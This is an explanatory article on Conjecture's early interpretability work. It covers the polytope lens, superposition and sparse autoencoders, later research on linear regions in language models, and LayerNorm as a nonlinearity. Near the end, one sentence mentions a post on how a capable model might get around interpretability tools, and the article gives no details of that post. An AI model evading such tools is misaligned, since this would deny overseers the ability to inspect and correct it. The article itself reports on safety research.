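# Conjecture's early interpretability research and its turn to cognitive emulation

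## Conjecture in 2022 and the problem its researchers took up

Conjecture is a London company that works on AI safety, mainly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want from them. In 2022, its first year, the company focused much of its research on reverse-engineering neural networks, the programs behind modern image classifiers and chatbots. Its researchers proposed a new unit for describing what happens inside a network, and in December they reported that a very simple tool could separate overlapping signals in artificial data. Two months later, the company made cognitive emulation its primary safety proposal. This was a plan to build AI systems that reason in human-like and bounded ways. Many of the interpretability researchers left soon afterwards.

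### The company and its money

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, an online collective that trained and publicly released large language models, and Alfour had run a firm that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. In *Conjecture*, a retrospective on the first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) date the company's formation to March 2022 and count five early employees besides the founders. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a commercial copy of UK company-register data, gives 9 March 2022 as the incorporation date, but one later account puts the founding in late 2021. Both may be right, since the founders had been discussing the project with researchers and funders for most of a year before they announced it.

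In its announcement on 8 April 2022, Conjecture (2022) named several investors: Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison (founders of the payments company Stripe), Arthur Breitman, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The company raised roughly 10 million dollars that year, mostly as commercial investment.

Conjecture was a for-profit company, which was unusual for alignment research. Its founders said they wanted an eight-figure sum quickly, and that the field's charitable funders seldom gave that much to an unproven team with odd research plans. They said venture capitalists set fewer conditions, and the founders kept complete control of the company. They planned for products to eventually pay for the research, with a separate team building software on Conjecture's own language models so that the researchers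 could work undisturbed.

Leahy and colleagues report that they ended up giving priority to established alignment funders when raising money, and that this took far more of the senior staff's time than they had expected. By November 2022, they thought they should have started developing products and seeking venture capital earlier. They had just begun to assemble a product team under a separate brand, Lemma Labs. FTX went bankrupt that same month, which removed one of the largest sources of funding for alignment research.

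### The researchers and what they could publish

Conjecture announced several lines of research in April. One was "scalable mechanistic interpretability", which followed the tradition of the researchers Chris Olah and David Bau but aimed for methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters. Examples included finding and editing the place where a language model stores a fact, and training one language model to label the neurons of another. In its first large project, the team took up the more basic question of what the parts of a network are.

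*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) lists eleven authors: Sid Black and Lee Sharkey as equal first authors, then Leo Grinsztajn, Eric Winsor, Dan Braun, Jacob Merizian, Kip Parker, Carlos Ramón Guevara, Beren Millidge, Alfour and Leahy. The rest of Conjecture's research in 2022 consisted of the *Simulators* essay, which treats GPT-like models as simulators of many text-producing processes rather than as agents with goals; a series of posts on the epistemology of alignment; and Refine, an incubator in which five participants tried to develop their own research agendas.

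All of this work fell under Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), a secrecy policy for information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a person can do. The company made the policy public on 29 July. Staff had to mark every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, but staff could discuss a private one with particular groups, such as another safety laboratory. Any new project that might conceivably advance AI capabilities started out as secret. Making a private project public required the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to everything.

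The rule covered code that trains networks faster, and it also barred staff from letting outsiders know that Conjecture was interested in using an already published technique for that purpose. It was this strict because secrets are hard to keep in a group. If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent. Conjecture's published papers therefore may not contain everything the team found, and a topic's absence from them is weak evidence that nobody worked on it.

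### What the inside of a network looks like

A training procedure produces a neural network by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good. The result is a working program that nobody wrote line by line and nobody has read. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out which parts of a trained network compute what, and how those parts combine to produce its behaviour. It is appealing for safety because tests of behaviour only cover the inputs that somebody thought to try, while a description of the mechanism might also cover the rest.

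A network consists of layers, and a layer consists of neurons. Each neuron takes the list of numbers x that comes in from the layer before, multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias b), and passes the total through a simple function. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, the neuron's output is

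ReLU(w · x + b) = max(0, w · x + b).

The neuron is "on" when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold set by the bias, and "off" otherwise. Without a nonlinearity like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

A layer's activation is the list of its neurons' outputs for one input. It helps to think of this list as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. InceptionV1, an image classifier that interpretability researchers have used for years as a test case, has a late layer that takes in 832 × 7 × 7 = 40,768 numbers per image, so each image is a point in a space of 40,768 dimensions.

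Researchers hope to find features in this space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "dog nose" or "text in French". The simplest guess is that each neuron represents one feature. Neuroscientists worked on much the same assumption for about a century, with success. Black and colleagues cite the cells in the frog's retina that detect small moving patches and the cells in the visual cortex that detect edges. There is also a mathematical reason to expect neurons to line up with features. In a purely linear network, rotating the axes would change nothing, but ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. Researchers call this the privileged basis hypothesis.

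The guess often fails. Neuron 233 in the InceptionV1 layer inception5a responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and Black and colleagues are unsure whether it also responds to boats. A neuron in the language model GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives like "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and those that respond to only one are called monosemantic. To find polysemantic neurons, a researcher collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and looks for separate groups among them. This takes some judgement, as the uncertainty about boats shows. A neuron that seems to respond to two things might be responding to one thing that people have no word for, though it is hard to think of one that would cover both dog noses and metal poles.

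A natural solution is to look at combinations of neurons. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of neurons, and the common view is that each feature has its own direction, with the activation's length along it measuring how strongly the feature is present. In a layer with two neurons, for example, "dog nose" might raise both equally, while "metal pole" raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The first neuron then responds to both features and looks polysemantic. But the features lie along the two diagonals, which are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them completely. Dimensionality reduction, a family of methods that summarise a cloud of points with a small set of directions, can often find such directions, and researchers had used it to do so before 2022.

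### Superposition

The rotation works because there are no more features than neurons. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so some overlap. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and Conjecture's team took up the problem they described.

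Three features can fit in a layer with two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Projecting the layer's activation onto a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The negative readings are interference, or false signals for absent features, and a ReLU at the next layer turns them into zeros. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the correct two features at half strength. If all three are present at that strength, they cancel and every reading is zero.

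So the network can represent an extra feature without losing accuracy, as long as the features seldom occur together. This is plausible for many properties of the world, since most pictures contain neither a dog's nose nor a metal pole. More crowding causes errors. With five directions in the same plane, 72 degrees apart, the neighbours of the active feature read 0.31, and a plain ReLU doesn't remove this because it is positive. A bias of −0.31 brings those readings to zero, but it also reduces the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69.

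Black and colleagues take this thresholding argument from Elhage's paper and illustrate it with two polysemantic neurons. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later "car" neuron can add their activations, with a threshold high enough that it fires only when both are on, as they are for a car wheel. The network can therefore compute well with neurons that make no sense individually.

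This makes the network harder to interpret. Principal component analysis, the standard form of dimensionality reduction, returns directions at right angles to each other. A plane has room for only two of those, so in the example with three features the method must miss at least one. If the three features occur equally often, one at a time and at equal strength, the points spread equally in all directions, and the two directions it returns are arbitrary. The same limit holds for a layer with thousands of neurons. The method can return at most as many directions as there are neurons, and under superposition there are more features than neurons. The number of features is also not known in advance.

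In 2022 it was an open question how much real networks used superposition. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because, as the two diagonals show, they also appear when features merely sit at an angle to the neurons. Elhage and colleagues had studied small artificial networks, whose features they knew because they had put them there. But if superposition was common, neither a catalogue of neurons nor a standard dimensionality reduction would give a complete list of what a layer represents. The case for interpretability as a safety tool rests heavily on having something like a complete list, because the feature one most wants to know about could be missing from a partial one.

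### Two attempts and a change of plan

Conjecture's researchers tried two ways around the obstacle within a few months. In the polytope work, they questioned whether directions were the right unit of description and looked instead at regions of activation space where a ReLU network behaves as a single linear map plus a constant. In the sparse autoencoder work, they kept directions but allowed more of them than the layer has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns these directions and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them.

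Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, traces the first rough ideas for cognitive emulation to the late summer of 2022, around the time of the polytope post. He wrote this a year and a half later, in an article that also recommends the approach to business customers, so the dating deserves some caution. The proposal's publication date is more certain, since Conjecture and GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum LessWrong, both give 25 February 2023.

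| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2022 | Incorporation of Conjecture Ltd |
| 8 April 2022 | Public announcement of the company |
| 29 July 2022 | Publication of the infohazard policy |
| September 2022 | Polytope post |
| 23 November 2022 | Retrospective on the first eight months, critical of the company's own progress |
| December 2022 | Report on sparse autoencoders |
| 25 February 2023 | Cognitive emulation post |
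| By June 2023 | Departure of Lee Sharkey and other interpretability researchers |
| 20 December 2023 | End of Sid Black's directorship, according to Endole |

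## The polytope lens: describing a network by its linear regions

Besides superposition, the effect of scaling activations gave Conjecture's researchers reason to doubt that directions are the right unit for describing a network. If features are directions, doubling an activation should double the strength of each feature without changing the network's classification. Black and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 by scaling up the hidden-layer activation produced by a picture of a cougar while keeping its direction fixed. The classification changed to cheetah.

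A purely linear network couldn't do this, because every class score would grow by the same factor and the highest would stay the highest. In a ReLU network, a longer activation can push later neurons over their thresholds, which changes the direction of the next layer's activation. The new answer was often a related category, as with the cheetah, which is still a big cat, so the team did not want to give up on directions. But a direction evidently keeps its meaning only within some range of sizes, and the idea of a direction doesn't specify that range. The team looked for the range's limits at the places where neurons switch on and off.

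### From one neuron to a polytope

A ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b is on for inputs x where w · x + b is positive and off where it is negative. The boundary, where w · x + b equals zero, is a line if the input has two dimensions, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more. The weights set the tilt of the boundary, and the bias shifts it away from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero.

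A layer of N neurons makes N of these cuts. Together they divide the input space into polytopes, which are convex pieces with flat sides. Some polytopes stretch to infinity. No neuron switches on or off inside a polytope, so the layer acts there as one affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. This map uses the layer's weights and biases, with the rows for all the "off" neurons set to zero.

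The next layer's neurons divide these polytopes further. Their cuts are straight within each first-layer polytope, because the network up to that point is affine there, but they can bend at the polytope's edge, where a first-layer neuron switches on or off. Since composing affine maps gives another affine map, the whole network computes a single affine map from input to output within each final polytope, however many layers it has. This description is exact for a ReLU network, whereas the simple view of features as directions ignores the switching.

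The number of polytopes can grow quickly with the dimension of the space. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces, but ten hyperplanes can divide a ten-dimensional space into 1,024, one for every combination of on and off neurons. Trained networks have fewer polytopes than the maximum, but still far too many to list. Black and colleagues instead label each polytope with a spline code, a string with one digit for every neuron in a chosen set of consecutive layers, 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The code identifies a region of the input space of the first of those layers. It also records the signal's path through those layers by showing which neurons are on.

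The term "spline" comes from approximation theory, where it means a function pieced together from simple parts. Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk had described neural networks this way four years earlier, in *Mad Max* (2018). They divide a space into regions and give each region r its own slopes α and offset β, so that the function's value at a point x in that region is α · x + β. If the function is convex, the right piece is always the one with the largest value, so there is no need to look up the region. The simplest interesting case is a ReLU neuron, which outputs the larger of two affine functions, one of which is always zero. A layer is a row of these functions, and a network is a chain of layers.

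Black and colleagues relied heavily on this theory. They trace the picture of hyperplanes to Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, who noted in 2010 that N units can create 2 to the power of N regions, each with its own linear model. In 2015 Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues had already clustered the codes of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The Conjecture team added the proposal that polytopes could be the basic unit of mechanistic interpretability, and ran tests on larger networks. They say that interpretability researchers, especially those working on language models, had largely overlooked the idea.

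### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to work out by hand shows what the constants do. It has two inputs, two neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

The two neurons divide the plane into four polytopes along the lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 1. The first digit of the code corresponds to h1 and the second to h2.

| Code | Where it applies | Output y |
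|---|---|---|
| 00 | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | 0 |
| 10 | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 − x2 |
| 01 | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 1 − x1 − x2 |
| 11 | x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 > 1 | 1 − 2·x2 |

Suppose that a positive y means "yes" and a negative y means "no". The input (0.5, 0.25) turns on only the first neuron, so its code is 10, and y = 0.25. The input (2, 1) lies in the same direction and is four times as long, but it turns on both neurons, with h1 = 1 and h2 = 2. Its code is 11 and y = −1, so the answer changes from yes to no.

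Without the constant −1, both lines pass through the origin, and the four polytopes become wedges that start there. Multiplying an input by a positive number keeps it in its wedge and multiplies y by the same factor, so the sign of y stays the same. The two inputs now give −0.5 and −2. In a network without biases, the direction of the input determines the sign of the output, so scale can affect the sign only if the network has biases.

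As t increases along the inputs (2t, t), the second neuron switches on at t = 1/3, where y is 1/3. From there y falls as 1 − 2t and reaches zero at t = 1/2, so the answer changes well inside polytope 11, although crossing the boundary made the change possible. Black and colleagues expected directions to keep their meaning when scaled within a single polytope. That is true of a linear map but not of an affine one, because the constant doesn't grow with the input.

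If we add a third neuron in a second layer, and it switches on when y exceeds 0.1, its boundary bends. The boundary is the diagonal line x1 − x2 = 0.1 in polytope 10 and the horizontal line x2 = 0.45 in polytope 11. The two pieces meet at (0.55, 0.45), on the line x1 + x2 = 1, where the second neuron switches.

### Why neighbouring polytopes act alike

Polytopes are useful for interpretation only because neighboring ones compute related functions. In the small network, going from code 10 to code 11 changes the output from x1 − x2 to 1 − 2·x2. The difference, −(x1 + x2 − 1), is the contribution of the neuron that switched on. It is zero at the boundary and grows in size with distance from it, so the output never jumps.

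In a large network, too, two polytopes that share a side have codes that differ in one digit, and their affine maps differ by one neuron's contribution. The number of digits in which two codes differ is their Hamming distance. The smaller it is, the fewer contributions have changed, and the more alike the two maps should be. This is true only on average, since a single neuron with very large weights can change the map a lot. In the small network, one flip affects half of the neurons, and the slopes change from (1, −1) to (0, −2). With thousands of neurons, a typical flip matters much less. Black and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between two maps directly, but they support the claim with this argument instead.

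The team concludes that a feature might be a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar maps. To treat two inputs alike, a network only has to send them to nearby polytopes. This is consistent with much of the older view, because activations in nearby polytopes usually point in similar directions. The team therefore needed cases where the two views lead to different predictions.

### Clusters and directions

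One of their predictions was that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions, each with a single meaning. For example, the direction of a neuron that responds to both dog noses and metal poles would pass through a dog-nose region and a separate metal-pole region.

To find such regions, they collected activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. For each image, they took the values of all channels at one fixed position. For text, they took six tokens (words or pieces of words) from each sequence of 1,024 and recorded the activations of all 3,072 neurons in a layer. They ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points, on these activations. Most of the clusters seemed to have one meaning. Some in InceptionV1 corresponded to particular kinds of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT-2 small corresponded to DNA sequences or particular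 emotional states.

They repeated this with spline codes instead of activations, using Hamming distance to compare codes, and again found clusters that made sense. One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for the patients in a medical trial. Other clusters contained decimal points, references to figures and tables, and spans of time. This is a little surprising, because a code records only whether each neuron is on, not how strongly. But each digit also indicates which side of a hyperplane the activation lies on, and thousands of these constraints together restrict it to a small region.

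This is weak evidence for polytopes. The researchers judged the clusters by reading examples, and they report, without giving a count, that most had one meaning. They labeled one cluster as words followed by commas, but added a question mark and an alternative reading. HDBSCAN also leaves out points that don't belong to any dense group, so the result doesn't cover them. More importantly, we would expect this result under almost any theory of neural networks. As Black and colleagues point out, networks compute fairly smooth functions, so activations that lie very close together usually mean similar things.

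The team then tested the strong version of their idea, which predicted that even directions found by dimensionality reduction would cut across clusters with different meanings. They used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes data as sums of a few non-negative parts, to find 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. For each direction, they measured how closely every activation was aligned with it and coloured the activations by cluster. The directions mostly didn't cut across clusters with different meanings. They looked largely monosemantic, as did those the team found in InceptionV1. The claim in the paper's abstract that directions "are not in general monosemantic" fits the individual neurons the team looked at, but not these directions.

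### Boundaries between classes

The next prediction was that polytope boundaries are denser between things that differ in meaning. First, under superposition, thresholds should lie between features, because the network needs them to stop one feature from activating another. Second, a classifier often has to separate classes that no single hyperplane can separate. An affine map can't make them separable, but a ReLU can fold the data at its boundary, and several folds together can separate the classes.

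There were too many boundaries to see a difference in pictures, so the researchers calculated their density by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' codes by the ordinary distance between their activations. The division is needed because images of different classes lie further apart, and would have more boundaries between them for that reason alone.

In the trained network, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes (t = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and this difference grew in the layers closer to the output. An untrained network showed no such difference. The growth makes sense because two pictures of dogs may share few lines and curves but will both contain fur and a face.

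The p-value is more impressive than the effect, which Black and colleagues call small. Their chart makes the difference look larger because its axis starts at 80 percent. The comparison also uses pairs of images, and if the same image appears in many pairs, the pairs aren't independent and the p-value overstates the evidence.

Geometry, rather than meaning, could also explain why paths between classes cross more boundaries. When the team looked at scaling, they found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between an activation and the origin, in every direction they tried. Activations of different classes tend to lie further apart, and the straight line between two distant activations can pass closer to the origin, and so closer to the shell, than the line between two neighbours. The untrained network can't rule this out, because it also lacked the shell. A better check follows an arc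 between two activations, which stays at roughly the same distance from the origin. The team did this for 200 pairs of images and reported a similar pattern, which counts against the geometric explanation. But they describe the trend as relatively weak in one of these plots, which follows a path through several intermediate classes.

### Scaling an activation

The last prediction concerned the cougar example again. If polytope boundaries mark the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, the classifier's answer should tend to change where scaling an activation up or down crosses many boundaries at once.

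Black and colleagues say their results partly supported this prediction. When they shrank an activation in the layer inception3a, it ran into the dense shell. As they enlarged it, it crossed fewer boundaries, yet the network's answer still changed, often several times. So the boundaries seemed to mark only the inner limit of the range. The shell is hard to interpret. It appeared even when the team replaced the activation with random noise, so it can't depend on the meaning of any particular direction. It was absent in the untrained network, but that network is a poor comparison because it gave the same answer to every input. The team suspects the shell comes from a quirk of its version of InceptionV1 but did not investigate.

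They suggest that a large activation may move a long way even when the map changes little. The two-neuron network shows a more exact reason. Between two boundaries, every class score changes linearly with the activation's size, so two scores with different slopes can cross anywhere. In that network, the answer changed at t = 1/2, although the last boundary was at t = 1/3. The theory of polytopes therefore never implied that answers change at the boundaries. The failed prediction is evidence against using polytopes to find where a direction stops being reliable, which was a large part of what the team wanted from them, but it isn't evidence against the geometry.

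### The debate on the forum

The team also posted the work on the Alignment Forum, where Neel Nanda raised two objections. Nanda is an interpretability researcher who had reverse-engineered a small network that does modular addition.

One commenter objected that training should strongly favour representing features as directions rather than polytopes because of LayerNorm, a step in language models that rescales an activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. Rescaling preserves the activation's direction but could move it into the wrong polytope. The scaling factor also depends on everything the model is representing at that moment, so the model can't easily compensate. However, another commenter said that some GPT-2 models seem to have a very large component in their activations that might preserve some information about scale.

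The authors said that Nanda's point seemed reasonable and that they hadn't thought much about LayerNorm. They added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If all the boundaries pass through the origin, the polytopes are unbounded and amount to directions. But every layer is nonlinear, and they thought an explanation of the network would probably have to account for that nonlinearity at some point.

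Nanda answered that the direction view had never depended on the network being linear. On that view, the nonlinear steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and researchers have to find out how. Any ReLU network can be described with polytopes, even one with random weights, so the question is whether polytopes make a trained network easier to understand.

Nanda's argument is the stronger one for language models. If every activation has the same length when it enters a layer, the problem that led the team to polytopes hardly arises. The boundaries still exist, but they divide up a set of directions. It is probably not a coincidence that the scaling experiments used InceptionV1, an image classifier without LayerNorm. GPT-2 also has smooth activation functions, so its polytopes have blurred edges. A later extension of the spline theory handles this by giving each region a probability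 and averaging the maps, but this description is less simple than a string of ones and zeros.

His other objection was about the clusters. The team had confirmed that they clustered whole activation vectors, and Nanda pointed out that this supports a rather intuitive claim, that a model maps similar examples to similar activations. The surprising claim would be that a single polysemantic direction breaks up into separate stretches, each with its own meaning. He asked whether the team had tested this by projecting every activation onto one such direction, which reduces it to a single number, and looking for meaningful clusters among those numbers. The paper doesn't include such a test, so it never really tested its central explanation of polysemantic neurons. The NMF experiment comes closest, but the directions there had mostly one meaning to begin with.

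### Why a cluster is not a feature

Even if every cluster had a clear meaning, a list of clusters would not be a list of features. Another commenter gave the example of a duck photographed on a sunny day. If "duck" and "sunny day" are directions, adding them represents a duck on a sunny day, and each can be studied separately. But if the units are regions, it isn't clear what would represent "sunny day" or how to add it to "duck".

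Black and colleagues describe the problem in terms of sparse coding, which explains each activation with a few active elements from a large dictionary. Clustering is the special case with exactly one active element, so a sunny duck needs its own cluster, with no stated connection to the clusters for rainy ducks and sunny beaches. For 20 features that can each be present or absent, a dictionary needs 20 elements, but clustering needs 2^20 clusters, or about a million, to cover every combination. In reply to the comment, Black and colleagues accepted that a small region might contain a combination of features and that clustering won't separate those features.

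The team also argued in the other direction. Suppose somebody found the full dictionary of features. Under superposition, each combination of features interferes differently, as in the example of three features in a plane, where a second feature halved the reading of the first. Whether a later neuron switches on therefore depends on the combination, and you can't work that out from a list of features without calculating the interference. If every combination behaved differently, it would make some sense to give each its own cluster. This is the best argument in the paper for paying attention to polytopes, and it doesn't depend on the experiments. How much it matters depends on how often the interference is large enough to flip a neuron, which the team did not measure.

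They hoped to combine the two approaches by looking for a dictionary of directions in the spline codes, where each direction would stand for a partial path through the network. They expected these paths to share neurons, which meant that adding them up wouldn't always work, and they did not yet know how to handle this. They also didn't know how to extend polytopes to attention, the part of a language model that multiplies information from different words together. In their paper, they write that they are "not sure" whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Conjecture later judged the practical use of polytopes to be negligible.

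### Linear regions after 2022

Nobody seems to have adopted single polytopes or their codes as units for interpreting language models. Researchers did return to regions, but they used larger ones or defined them differently.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gives one reason. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output. The study looks for regions of this space where the model's output stays nearly the same, and its initial results suggest that these are much larger than polytopes. If so, most polytope boundaries make no noticeable difference to what the model does, and describing the model by single polytopes gives far too much detail. Conjecture's idea of grouping neighbouring polytopes still holds, but it then depends on where each group ends, which the codes alone don't show. The study also notes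 that normalisation keeps activations close to the surface of a sphere, which supports Nanda's point about scale.

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, including Balestriero, 2025) applied spline theory to sparse autoencoders, which researchers had meanwhile adopted for finding features. A sparse autoencoder gives every dictionary element a score, w · x + b, and one common version keeps only the K highest scores. As long as the same elements are kept, the whole autoencoder is a single affine map, so the set of kept elements works like a spline code.

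The regions have a neat geometry. Element i beats element j when its score is higher. The squared distance between x and w is |x|² − 2·w · x + |w|², so a higher score is the same thing as a smaller value of

|x − w|² − (2b + |w|²).

With K = 1, each activation therefore goes to the element whose centre is nearest, after adjusting each squared distance by an offset specific to that centre. The resulting regions form a power diagram. Budd and colleagues show that the regions for larger K also form a power diagram, with one cell for every possible set of K selected elements.

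This makes the link between clustering and dictionaries precise. The standard clustering method, k-means, replaces every point with the centre of its cluster. Budd and colleagues show that a sparse autoencoder generalises this, with an affine map in each region instead of a fixed point. They also prove that the most accurate method of this type would give every region its own centre and its own set of directions. In a test on 100 points from three clusters, the autoencoder's error fell between that of k-means and that of k-means with one extra direction per cluster, as the theory predicts. But if each region has its own directions, a coordinate in one region is unrelated to the same coordinate in another. A sparse autoencoder shares its directions across regions, which loses some accuracy but lets "sunny" mean the same thing in all of them.

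Budd and colleagues also used the splines to develop a new way to train these autoencoders, which alternates between adjusting the regions and calculating the best dictionary for them. When data was scarce, it worked better than ordinary training on handwritten digits and on activations from Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. With the version that keeps the K highest scores, it did worse on Gemma and was often unstable. The regions they describe belong to the autoencoder, not to the language model under study.

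Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, returned to regions in the model's own activation space. They fitted a statistical model that describes the activations as up to 32,000 overlapping clouds, each with a centre and ten directions in which its points vary. An activation is then the centre of its cloud plus its offset from that centre. For example, one cloud in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B groups uses of the word "National", and directions within it separate sports leagues from committees and historic registers. The offset describes differences inside a region, which is part of what Conjecture's clusters lacked.

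The offsets mattered in one test, which was to find the part of Gemma-2-2B's activations that determines its answers to multiple-choice questions. The score was 80 percent with centres and offsets but 39 percent with the centres alone, which identify only the region. For facts such as the continent a city belongs to, the centres were enough. The method also steered the models' output better than sparse autoencoders in most settings, although asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than either. The clouds are defined by where activations gather rather than where neurons switch, so this work doesn't use spline codes.

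Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, come closest to the original proposal. They start at the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a linear score and predicts the token with the highest score. By the same algebra as above, this divides the space into a power diagram with one cell per token, and they define a concept as one such cell or a union of several. They then work backwards through the earlier layers. If the model reads only one token, attention becomes a linear step, and the whole model divides each layer's space into linear regions. For models with smooth activation functions, they use an approximation. They label each region with the cell that its activations would eventually reach without the influence of other words. That influence then appears as jumps from one region to another.

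The method reads an activation by switching off attention to all other words in the remaining layers and checking which token comes out. The test prompts describe a fictional world in which two cities have swapped names, then ask about a third city. A typical prompt mentions Marseille and Lyon, then asks for the city of the Louvre. The models nearly always answered with one of the swapped cities. At layer 20 of Microsoft's Phi-2, the reading ranked the correct city first in 56 percent of the prompts about Paris, 31 percent of those about London and 49 percent of those about Berlin. An older method that applies the last layer directly to the activation got 5, 15 and 0 percent. Results on other models varied widely, down to 6 percent for London on Gemma-2-9B.

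The evidence for their definition of a concept is weaker. On Phi-2, it separated animals from plants with an error rate of 11.1 percent, compared with 12.1 percent for an earlier definition based on directions, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. On Gemma-2-2B, the earlier definition did better. Linear regions justify the method, but using it only requires running the rest of the network, not finding any regions. Many regions share each label, so the meaning again belongs to a large group of regions.

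Ma and Wolfinger build on the mathematical literature on linear regions. They do not cite the Conjecture paper, and neither do Shafran and colleagues or Budd and colleagues. Ma and Wolfinger have not yet tested whether pushing an activation into a different region changes the model's behaviour as the labels predict.

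## Short studies of weights, normalisation and language-model internals

Conjecture's interpretability team spent months on the polytope paper. In the autumn of 2022, the team switched to short studies, which it published quickly and often in rough form. The studies covered the normalisation step inside language models, basic statistics of a model's weights and activations, and how much of what a model has learned can be inferred from its weights alone.

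In November, Sharkey, Black and Millidge surveyed the field in Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), drawing on conversations with researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. The main hope was to list every feature a network represents, including those in superposition, so that researchers could check that none breaks a given rule. But the three warned that this might not be enough, because a network might also use the length of an activation to carry meaning, as the polytope team had suspected, or learn dense correlations that don't break down into anything people can name. They also wanted the field to agree on a few open models, with several training runs and many saved checkpoints, to study in depth as biologists have studied fruit flies and mice. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) later wrote a similar overview,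 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, with about 30 researchers from 18 organisations.

The team also published a post on how a capable model might get around interpretability tools. Leahy and colleagues considered it more thorough than earlier discussions, but conceptual rather than technical.

### LayerNorm as a nonlinearity

LayerNorm is the rescaling step that the best objection to polytopes is based on. Many researchers paid it little attention because its purpose is to keep training stable. In Conjecture's *Re-Examining LayerNorm*, Eric Winsor looked at what else it can do.

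LayerNorm takes a list of numbers x, subtracts the list's mean from each of them, and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β:

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − mean(x)) / √(var(x) + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The list (1, 2, 6) has a mean of 3, and subtracting it gives (−2, −1, 3). Dividing by the standard deviation, about 2.16, then gives (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39). If we ignore ε, the list (2, 4, 12) gives the same result.

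*Re-Introducing LayerNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes the geometry of these steps. Subtracting the mean removes the activation's component along the vector (1, 1, ..., 1). Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the rest a fixed length, the square root of the number of coordinates. Every activation therefore lies on the same sphere, which the gains then stretch and the bias shifts.

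LayerNorm is nonlinear because doubling its input leaves its output unchanged, whereas a linear map's output would double. Winsor showed that a network can compute with this nonlinearity if it shifts or stretches the activation first. For example, points (x, y) on a circle of radius 1 could represent temperatures, with x running from −1 (very cold) to 1 (very hot). The network adds 2 to each x, and the result is scaled back to length 1. The very hot point (1, 0) goes to (3, 0) and returns to (1, 0). The very cold point (−1, 0) goes to (1, 0) and stays there. The mild point (0, 1) goes to (2, 1) and then to about (0.89, 0.45). Both extremes now have an x of 1 and the mild point has 0.89, so the next layer can tell extreme temperatures from mild ones with a threshold.

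Winsor calls this folding, and it works roughly like taking an absolute value. Stretching the x-axis before normalising instead pushes most points towards −1 or 1, which approximates the sign of x. A network with three units per layer and normalisation as its only nonlinearity learned to separate two interlocking spirals. According to Conjecture, such a network can also learn to recognise handwritten digits.

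These were toy problems, and they don't show that large language models use LayerNorm in this way. Later work suggests that some of them hardly need it once training is over. In August 2024, the safety organisation Apollo Research released a version of GPT-2 small without any LayerNorm, described in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*. Its prediction error on web text was 3.014, compared with 2.989 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extends this to every GPT-2 model, with the error rising by only 0.03 for the largest. The original models may still have used folding, since the other layers could adjust during the extra training, but whatever LayerNorm computed could be replaced with little extra training and only a small increase in error.

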